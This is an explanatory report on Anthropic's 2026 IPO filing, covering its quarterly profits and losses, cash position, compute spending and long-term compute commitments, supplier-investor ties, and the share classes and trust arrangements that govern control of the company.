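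| Quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Share of revenue | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$1.667 billion (by subtraction) | −35% | −13% |
| Second | $0.974 billion | 8% | 19% |
| Third | −$0.567 billion | −3% | 15% |

Anthropic reports adjusted margins for each quarter, which provide a separate check on this split. Multiplying them by revenue gives an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter and an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion in the second. The total, an adjusted profit of roughly $1.6 billion, matches Anthropic's half-year figure.

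Second-quarter profit also beat Anthropic's own forecast. In May, the company told investors it expected an operating profit of $559 million, which didn't count pay in shares as a cost, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. The actual profit was higher even after counting it. The newsletter had called the expected profit "conditional" because SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, charged a reduced rate in May and June before moving to $1.25 billion a month. The discount over those two months was at most $2.5 billion, but even half that would account for the entire second-quarter profit.

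Anthropic was losing money again by the third quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing is more worrying for investors because it also lowered the adjusted margin, which excludes donations.

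### What the adjusted figure leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the half-year was $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, compared with an adjusted loss equal to 159% of revenue a year earlier. The adjusted figure excludes about $2.3 billion in share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million.

One reason to leave out pay in shares is that it can't make the company run short of money. The recorded cost also depends on the shares' value when they are awarded, so two companies with identical staff can report very different expenses if one had a funding round just before its awards. Many private companies also promise shares that staff receive only if the company goes public, and must then record several years of such pay in a single quarter. An investor who wants to know whether Claude is becoming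 cheaper to provide relative to what customers pay for it has good reason to ignore these swings.

But employees accept shares in place of salary, and if Anthropic stopped offering them, it would have to pay more cash or lose people to rivals. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces their part of the company. The expense also recurs every year. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter implies that it left out about $3.1 billion of expenses, including the $2.0 billion donation charge. If the remaining $1.1 billion or so was all pay in shares, it comes to about $200,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees in three months. An expense that large is hard to treat as incidental at a company that depends on scarce researchers, and any test of whether Anthropic is profitable should include it.

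The donation charge is harder to judge. It is unrelated to the cost of serving customers, and a charge of $2.0 billion in one quarter may not recur at that size. But matching employees' donations benefits those employees, and may help Anthropic recruit people who plan to donate much of their wealth. Issuing shares for the programme also dilutes other shareholders, and Cape Fear Advisors lists the shares that Anthropic already owes under it among those the company may still issue.

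The reported adjusted margin for the third quarter also changed. In late October, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report that put it at 11%, but the amended filing a few days later put it at 15%. On revenue of $17 billion, the difference is about $700 million, so either the preliminary results or the definition changed.

### Cash flow and capital spending

Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. A company can have an operating loss and still take in cash, partly because share-based pay is a cost that uses no cash. Adding back the $2.3 billion of costs excluded from adjusted profit turns the operating loss into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. That leaves a further $2.3 billion of the net cash to explain.

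Timing explains part of the $2.3 billion, as Franzen reports from the filing. If a customer pays $12 million in January for a year's service, Anthropic has all the cash at once but counts only $1 million of revenue each month. A June supplier bill that Anthropic pays in July lowers June's profit but not June's cash. A fast-growing company keeps benefiting from this because each month's new prepayments and unpaid bills are larger than the last month's. When growth slows, the benefit shrinks, and it can reverse if sales fall. Interest received probably also explains some of the $2.3 billion.

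Cash flow stayed positive in the third quarter despite the operating loss. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months, which means about $2.7 billion of it came between July and September.

Capital spending, the money that goes into equipment and other long-lasting assets, was only $482 million in the half-year because Anthropic has mostly rented its computing capacity. Tully subtracts this spending from operating cash flow to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. He reports that the company is now starting to buy chips and equip some data centres itself, which would make the half-year's capital spending a poor guide to later periods.

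### How much cash Anthropic held

Parekh gives $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Tully gives $122 billion and says only that this was after the $65 billion funding round in late May. The higher figure is better supported. Mowshowitz reports about $131 billion from the same filing, and Sacra lists $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments on 30 September, a total of $131.9 billion. Tully's figure may leave out some of the investments.

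The $146.6 billion that Nolan reports for 30 September is Anthropic's total liquidity, which also includes $14.8 billion it could borrow under existing credit lines. All these figures predate the money from the listing.

Anthropic's operations generated about $2.7 billion in cash in the third quarter, but its cash balance grew by only about $0.2 billion. It must have spent the other $2.5 billion outside daily operations, on things such as equipment or acquisitions, so capital spending may already have risen.

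By June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so Mowshowitz concludes that "Anthropic has spent very little money". The difference is a little over $9 billion for the company's whole history, while its reported net losses for the eighteen months to June add up to about $123 billion. The small difference does not show that Anthropic's costs were low, because customers' payments covered most of them and $110.8 billion of the funding had arrived in the previous six months, leaving little time to spend it.

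### Which measure answers which question

| Question about the first half of 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did sales cover the full cost of running the business? | Operating result | −$0.693 billion |
| Would they have done so without pay in shares and non-cash gifts? | Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion |
| Did the business bring in more cash than it used, including for equipment? | Free cash flow | $3.45 billion |
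| How did the accounts value everything, including investors' claims on future shares? | Net result | −$80.7 billion |

The operating result is the best of the four measures for judging whether Anthropic's business is profitable, because it includes the cost of paying staff in shares and excludes changes in Anthropic's own valuation. By that measure, the company was close to breaking even in mid-2026 but had not yet made a profit two quarters in a row. Free cash flow and the cash balance better show whether it can pay its bills over the next year, but neither includes the computing capacity that Anthropic has promised to buy in later years.

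The number of shares Amazon can still claim is more useful to a prospective investor than the net loss. The notes will add about 1.55 billion shares to the 13.2 billion outstanding after the offering, an increase of roughly 12%. As long as the shares trade above $3.37, the size of the next revaluation charge won't change how many shares the notes add.

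## What Anthropic has spent on compute and what it has promised to buy

Anthropic's largest expense is compute. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half of its operating expenses. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts that at 55% of revenue, down from about 200% a year earlier. Anthropic attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. That cost changes little with the number of customers, so compute would take up a larger share of revenue if sales fell.

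### How much of the bill goes to serving customers

A lab uses compute both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other internal use. The split is an estimate, because a lab can use the same chips to serve customers and to train models at different times of day.

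Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research, which can't be right because it exceeds the whole compute bill. The figure is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, including researchers' pay. Adding it to the $2.4 billion and the $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships gives $15.3 billion. That leaves $1.7 billion of the $17.0 billion in operating expenses for administration, which is plausible.

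### Whether Anthropic loses money on each query

Anthropic did not lose money on its average query in the first half of 2026, although critics of AI companies often claim that labs lose money on every query and that more use therefore means larger losses. The company spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar they paid. Including the cloud marketplaces' share would raise that to at most 25 cents, if the share was 6% to 10% of revenue. Even if all of Anthropic's research compute were counted as a cost of serving queries, the cost would be 55 cents.

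The claim was much closer to the truth a year earlier. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose by 135%, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. That was about 88 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's $1.163 billion in revenue. If the marketplaces took the same share then as they do now, Anthropic had only a few cents of each dollar left.

An average can also hide queries that lose money. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses $300 worth of compute costs Anthropic $100, which lighter users have to make up. This matters less at Anthropic than at a company that relies on subscriptions, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees. Companies can also classify the cost of serving free users as marketing, which would make paying customers look cheaper to serve.

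Critics have a better case when they count the cost of research. Anthropic would need far less compute if it stopped training new models, but customers would soon leave for rivals' newer ones. Research is therefore a recurring cost of keeping customers. This makes the 55 cents a fairer guide than the 15 cents to whether the business can cover its costs, though the 15 cents shows whether another query adds to profit.

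### The compute efficiency ratio

Anthropic reports its revenue divided by its compute costs, a measure it calls compute efficiency. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, and Tully gives the ratio as 2.08.

The ratio can be calculated for seven quarters from other published figures. Parekh gives the compute cost per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and its growth since. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a compute bill of $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026), an investment firm's blog post, relays a nine-month increase of $14.4 billion, and subtraction then gives the figure for the third quarter of 2025.

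| Quarter | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic can have a ratio above 1 and still lose money, because it also pays its staff, the cloud marketplaces and other suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $1.40 for every dollar it spent on compute and had an operating loss of $1.67 billion. It needed a ratio of about 1.8 to break even in the third quarter, or 1.5 without the charge for matching employees' donations.

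The ratio also counts the cost of research but not its later benefits. If Anthropic had halved its research compute in the first half of 2026, its ratio for the period would have risen from 1.8 to about 2.9, even though the cut might have left it with worse models and fewer customers a year later. An investor who saw the ratio improve would need to know whether serving customers had become cheaper or the company had done less training.

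Without the cloud marketplaces' share of sales, the second-quarter ratio would be about 1.9. The price of capacity has a larger effect. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, and if the discount was worth $1.25 billion, half the maximum, the ratio at full price would have been about 1.7. That is almost the same as the third-quarter ratio, so part of the apparent decline from the second quarter to the third may be due to the discount ending.

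Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute contracts in the third quarter, about half of its compute costs for the quarter. Between the second and third quarters, compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents in extra compute costs. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as the long-term capacity comes online.

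AdValorem relays a "compute gross margin" that fell from 52% in the second quarter to 42% in the third. This is the same information expressed as the percentage of revenue left after paying for all compute. The ordinary gross margin, which excludes the cost of research compute, would be about 85% for the first half. PitchBook calculated that the May valuation required a gross margin of only 40% to 50% in 2030, but Anthropic's 85% depends on how it divides the cost of compute between customers and research. If it counted more of that cost as serving customers, the margin would fall without any change in profit.

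### Contracts for future compute

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its October filing described the main contracts but left their total blank, so journalists added them up and got different results. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion in its 2 November amendment. A week later it raised this to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. Nearly all of this total is for compute and infrastructure.

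The contracts fall into a few types. Under a cloud service contract, the supplier owns and runs the machines, and Anthropic pays to use them. Under an equipment lease, Anthropic rents particular chips, such as TPUs, Google's custom AI chips. The table combines contract terms from Sean, Zinner, Kahn and Parekh.

| Supplier | Type | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud service | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
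| Amazon | Cloud service | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Cloud service | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Cloud service | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale, Lambda and others | Cloud service | About $85 billion (by subtraction) | Varies | Varies |
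| Broadcom | Equipment lease for TPUs | About $161 billion | Five years | |
| Others, including data-centre operators | Leases and purchases | About $250 billion (by subtraction) | Up to 2045 | Varies |
| Google and others | Later agreement for TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, outside the total | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | |

The $250 billion remainder includes leases for facilities that have not yet opened. Some of these probably belong to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to equip data centres for its own use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute. Anthropic will also buy the chips itself in some cases, according to Tully, who says chips and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. The plan reduces Anthropic's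 dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but makes it responsible for equipment that could become outdated.

### Why the published totals differ

The totals differ mostly because journalists included different types of contract. The lowest comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which appeared in September, before the public filing and before Anthropic signed some of its SpaceX contracts and leases.

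Forlini adds $417 billion of contracts with various providers to the later TPU agreement, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed its large Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts after that. Tully counts $630 billion across seven cloud contracts and equipment leases, excluding the later TPU agreement. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud services alone, and up to $750 billion with leases.

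The totals of $750 billion and about $800 billion may differ only in whether they include interest. Forlini gives $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest, while Parekh gives $161 billion for five-year TPU leases through Broadcom. If these are the same leases, the interest would be about $36 billion.

| Published total | What it includes or most likely includes |
|---|---|
| $517 billion (The Information) | Deals known by September |
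| $542 billion to $567 billion (Forlini) | $417 billion of contracts and the later TPU agreement |
| $630 billion (Tully) | Cloud services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion (Kahn) | $475 billion of cloud services, $125 billion of leases without interest, and the top estimate for the later agreement |
| About $800 billion (Parekh) | As above, but with leases at $161 billion, which gives $786 billion |
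| $900.9 billion (Anthropic) | All purchase commitments and leases, without the later agreement |

Anthropic's own total is the best of these figures because it covers every contract of a defined size and investors can sue if it is materially wrong. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total, which would bring the sum above $1 trillion. These payments include the later TPU agreement, and their size depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and at what price.

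Anthropic also doesn't have to pay the whole $900.9 billion in all circumstances. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion version came from agreements that a party could end or that depended on conditions. For example, a supplier might first have to borrow money, find a site or get a permit. Without these agreements, the total is $681.6 billion.

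Anthropic may also be able to avoid some of the remaining $681.6 billion. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional or terminable part is due in the year to September 2027. SpaceX alone expects to charge about $3.1 billion a month from December, so most of that year's SpaceX payments must be outside that part. If the total includes the full value of the SpaceX contracts, Anthropic could avoid much more than $213.8 billion by ending them early.

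### Which contracts Anthropic cannot cancel

Anthropic's largest non-cancellable cloud contracts set a minimum spend. For example, if the company promised to buy at least $100 of cloud services and used only $70, it would still have to pay the remaining $30. Suppliers call this final payment a "true-up". The Google and Amazon contracts work this way, with some adjustments and exceptions.

Tully calculates that 70% of his $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $269 billion, and the Broadcom leases would bring that to $430 billion. These four suppliers could therefore account for nearly all of the $441 billion.

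The SpaceX contracts are far more flexible. They cannot end before January and March 2027, but after that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could stop paying by the middle of 2027, long before it had spent $120.5 billion. But SpaceX can leave too. The contracts cost $3.1 billion a month, about two and a half times the original rate, and Anthropic would find that much capacity hard to replace at short notice.

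A binding contract gives a supplier the right to payment, but it doesn't ensure that Anthropic will have the money or that the supplier will deliver. Microsoft can charge only for capacity it has handed over, and Sean notes that some of the chip capacity Microsoft rents from others is arriving late. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has warned that some suppliers need outside financing for chips and buildings. If they can't get it, Anthropic will owe them less, but it may have to buy more short-term capacity at high prices.

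### Why most of this is not on the balance sheet

Accountants mostly leave purchase commitments off the balance sheet because the supplier has not yet delivered and the buyer has not yet paid. If Anthropic uses $1 billion of Amazon's capacity in September and pays in October, it records a $1 billion debt at the end of September but nothing for the capacity it will use in 2031.

US companies must put nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, but only from the day the asset becomes available to them. A contract counts as a lease if the customer controls particular equipment, such as a set of chips reserved for that customer. If the supplier can choose which machines to use, it is usually a service contract. The TPU leases will therefore appear on Anthropic's balance sheet as the chips become available, while most future cloud payments will appear only in the notes.

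This difference will affect comparisons over time. If Anthropic replaces a ten-year cloud contract with a ten-year equipment lease at the same price, its recorded debts will rise sharply. Part of the cost may also move from operating expenses to interest, which could make the operating result and the compute efficiency ratio look better.

Anthropic also gets chips through separate companies that borrow money to buy them. In June, Augment described a debt deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A company created for the deal would use the money to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The news site Forkast reports that the safest part of the debt depends on Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic would not list the loan among its debts because it is not the borrower, but it would normally list the rent it owes for chips already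 delivered.

### What happens if growth slows

The required payments rise steeply after the first year. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Payments in the 39 months after September 2027 therefore come to $380.9 billion, or about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of $39 billion a year.

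Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows by only 5% a quarter from now on, compared with 47% in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 22% a year, which would be fast for most large companies. Suppose also that Anthropic spends a third of its revenue on everything other than compute, about the same share as in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. Finally, suppose it buys no compute beyond its commitments, cancels none of them, and pays for them in equal monthly amounts after the first year.

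| Year to 30 September | Revenue | Left for compute | Payments due | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $76.7 billion | $51.2 billion | $70.7 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 2028 | $93.3 billion | $62.2 billion | $117.2 billion | $55.0 billion |
| 2029 | $113.4 billion | $75.6 billion | $117.2 billion | $41.6 billion |

The shortfalls would total about $145 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic could cover them with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it had in September and the $117.6 billion, before fees, that it received from the IPO and the private placement. But it would have spent more than half of that money on capacity that its customers were not paying for. With no growth at all, the shortfall would be about $259 billion, slightly more than the two sums combined.

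Doing less research would not save much in this scenario, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the idle chips. It could use them to serve customers instead, but only if there were enough demand. Ending the SpaceX contracts, which cost $3.1 billion a month, would help most. If the payment schedule includes them in full, ending them would save about $37 billion a year and cut the 2028 shortfall to about $18 billion.

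Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and can't pay if it orders too much. EconoTimes reports that Amodei planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected actual growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. Investors can't check whether the current commitments follow that rule, because Anthropic signed most of the largest contracts later and its prospectus contains no revenue forecast.

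### Suppliers that also invest in Anthropic

Several companies that sell compute to Anthropic also fund it. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through 2030. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw the extra money only if it meets revenue targets and conditions in certain compute contracts. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the IPO. Google did so in November, so less may now be available.

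Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares under an agreement signed in April, in addition to the convertible notes it already held. It also offers up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion. Zinner says that Anthropic unlocks each step by meeting milestones for compute capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's report, say that Amazon must meet them by delivering the capacity. In both accounts, Amazon invests more as Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centres grows. When the convertible notes mature, Amazon can choose to recover its loan by paying less of what it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

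Broadcom's financing is tied most directly to a purchase. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers credit that Anthropic can use only for the rent. Forlini puts the potential amount at $42 billion. The three companies' remaining offers add up to as much as $77 billion, slightly more than Anthropic must pay all its suppliers in the year to September 2027.

Chipmakers have made similar arrangements. AllMind lists an investment of up to $15 billion by Microsoft and Nvidia alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Forkast, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion alongside a deal for chips that draw two gigawatts of power. The memory chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined the $65 billion round in May. An announcement posted by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, shows that $15 billion of the round was money that large cloud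 companies had already promised.

Many of these suppliers bought shares in the private placement alongside the IPO. Anthropic sold 313 million shares for $26.0 billion to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Parekh describes this as the whole AI chip supply chain investing in Anthropic. All seven received Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to "strategic business partners", according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

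Because the seven companies paid the IPO price, they probably did not overpay in return for orders. At the end of the first trading day, their shares were worth about $4.4 billion more than the companies had paid. The placement supplied about 22% of the money Anthropic received from the listing, which would cover less than five months of the payments due in the year to September 2027.

### Whether the money only circulates

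Critics object that such deals can make an industry look healthier than it is. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and the lab reports a successful funding round, although no outside customer has paid anything. If investors then raise the lab's valuation, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake in the lab. Each company's results seem to confirm the other's, but both depend on the same investment.

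In this example, however, the cloud company does have to build data centres, buy chips and pay for electricity, and the lab gets capacity it can use to serve customers. Paying suppliers partly in shares is a normal way for a company with more orders than cash to finance growth. The arrangement becomes a problem if outside customers never pay enough to cover the cost.

Anthropic's customers pay enough to cover its current compute costs. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and compute costs of $18.8 billion. Some of that revenue came from its suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are also customers. But even if all five of Anthropic's largest customers were suppliers, everyone else would have paid about $24.9 billion, more than the cost of compute. The evidence doesn't support the claim that suppliers' money creates most of Anthropic's demand.

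The objection is stronger for future contracts. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic's commitments are more than eighty times as large. Suppliers have promised too little to fill that gap, so the money must come from future customers or new investors. The suppliers' confidence is weak evidence that those customers will appear, since each supplier benefits from an order today even if it is unsure about demand in 2030.

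These ties also concentrate losses. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the future sales Amazon's cloud business has under contract. If Anthropic could no longer pay, Amazon would lose those sales, and its shares and notes in Anthropic would fall in value. Anthropic could lose funding at the same time, because Google can postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses its revenue targets.

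## Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes. Seven of Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect four of its seven directors. When the founders agree, they win any general shareholder vote. People who bought shares in the IPO can vote, but Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

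### What each class of share can do

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and it summarises their rights on the cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026). Only Class A trades on the Nasdaq.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
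| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share always has 501 votes for every 499 that Class A holders have, so selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1% of those votes. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding that 50.1% to the Trust's majority of board seats, because the two figures concern different votes.

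A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Outside shareholders therefore have real influence only when the founders are deadlocked, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count towards the result.

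The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven gave away 98%, they would together own about 34 million shares, or about 0.25% of the company, and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

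The seven founders who will control Anthropic are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not among them. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus in which Anthropic states that Mann will have no part in deciding how the Class F share votes.

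In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before this arrangement. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a version that The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared to Palantir's. Palantir is a data-analysis company whose three founders hold stock with an adjustable number of votes. Anthropic's private investors thus had a say in the change, while buyers in the IPO could only accept it or not buy shares.

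### Who prevails in three decisions

| Decision | While the Class F share exists | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the four Class T directors | The Trust, though employees may decide on one seat | The Trust |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Class A holders |
| Approving a merger | The board and the founders must both agree | The board and Class A holders must both agree |
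| Ending the Trust's powers | Needs the Trust's consent | 85% of ordinary shareholders, or the Trust with the board's approval |

The trustees can appoint and remove only three of their four directors without anyone else's approval. The fourth holds a "designated" seat. When the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. Class E exists for votes of this kind. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described it in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

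That one seat can decide who has the majority. If the trustees want a board that would dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, they can install three directors who favour this. But if the committee rejects their fourth choice and employees back the committee, the trustees are one vote short. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is true of the deciding seat but not in general, because the founders and employees cannot remove the other three Trust directors. If all four Trust directors are already in office and vote together, the founders have no shareholder vote that would stop them.

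In late October the Trust's directors held only three of the six filled board seats, because one of their seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. On most matters, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could therefore have decided a three-three split.

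Outside investors also lost control of their one board seat with the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that private investors usually buy, had elected Razavi to it. The founders now use their Class F share to fill that seat and the two that the Amodeis hold.

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the board must normally agree to a merger before shareholders vote on it, and a majority of the votes must then support it. If a rival offered $150 a share and the Trust's four directors refused, shareholders would not get to vote. If the board accepted, the founders could still block the deal, or approve it against the wishes of every other shareholder. A buyer that bought every Class A share on the market without the board's agreement would have 49.9% of the votes, which would not guarantee that it could elect any directors.

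The Trust's powers are the hardest to change. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter change that would harm its special rights, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. According to loops, the charter before the listing required the Trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to convert that share into ordinary stock. The founders therefore cannot abolish the Trust with their 50.1% alone. The trustees also have no power to take away the founders' votes.

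### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' control can end in two ways. From November 2036, ten years after the IPO, they may choose to give it up. It also ends automatically once fewer than three of the seven have been members of Founder LLC for 90 days. With three left, two would form a majority and could cast 50.1% of the votes.

Dina reports that each founder can also name successors in a confidential ranked list. If those successors count towards the minimum of three, founder control could last well beyond the founders' careers, and shareholders would not know in advance who was next in line.

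Once the Class F share has gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. They won't be able to replace all three at once, because the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies once used such staggered boards mainly to fend off hostile takeovers, and most large US companies have since moved to electing every director each year. The Trust will still elect the majority, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that stage.

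Ordinary shareholders would gain full control only if both the founders' control and the Trust ended. After the founders' control lapses, holders of 85% of the ordinary shares can vote to end the Trust, so holders of just over 15% could block that. The trustees can also choose to withdraw if the board approves. Even without the Trust, shareholders would need to win two annual elections to replace most of a seven-member board, because directors' terms are staggered.

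### The duties of a public benefit corporation

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

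The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of the three. A court will generally accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. For example, Anthropic's board could delay a profitable model because it thought the model was dangerous, or release it because the revenue would pay for safety research. Either decision would probably survive a lawsuit. In practice the duty gives directors more freedom than it takes away, and they can even turn down the highest bid for the company.

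Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For Anthropic, 2% would be about 264 million shares, worth $22 billion at the offering price, but $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so a fairly small fund could bring a case. A person harmed by Claude who owns no shares could not, but might have other legal claims. The Trust's single Class T share, which has no economic value, would not qualify it to sue either, but the trustees can replace directors.

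At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must also give shareholders a statement on how it has pursued its purpose and served the people it affects. Delaware does not require an outside body to check the statement.

KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Trust's Class T share. But that person would choose most of the directors who decide what the provisions require, and the courts would give those directors the same latitude.

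### The exchange rules Anthropic may skip

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. A controlled company does not need a majority-independent board, or independent directors to set executive pay and choose board nominees, but it still needs an audit committee made up only of independent directors.

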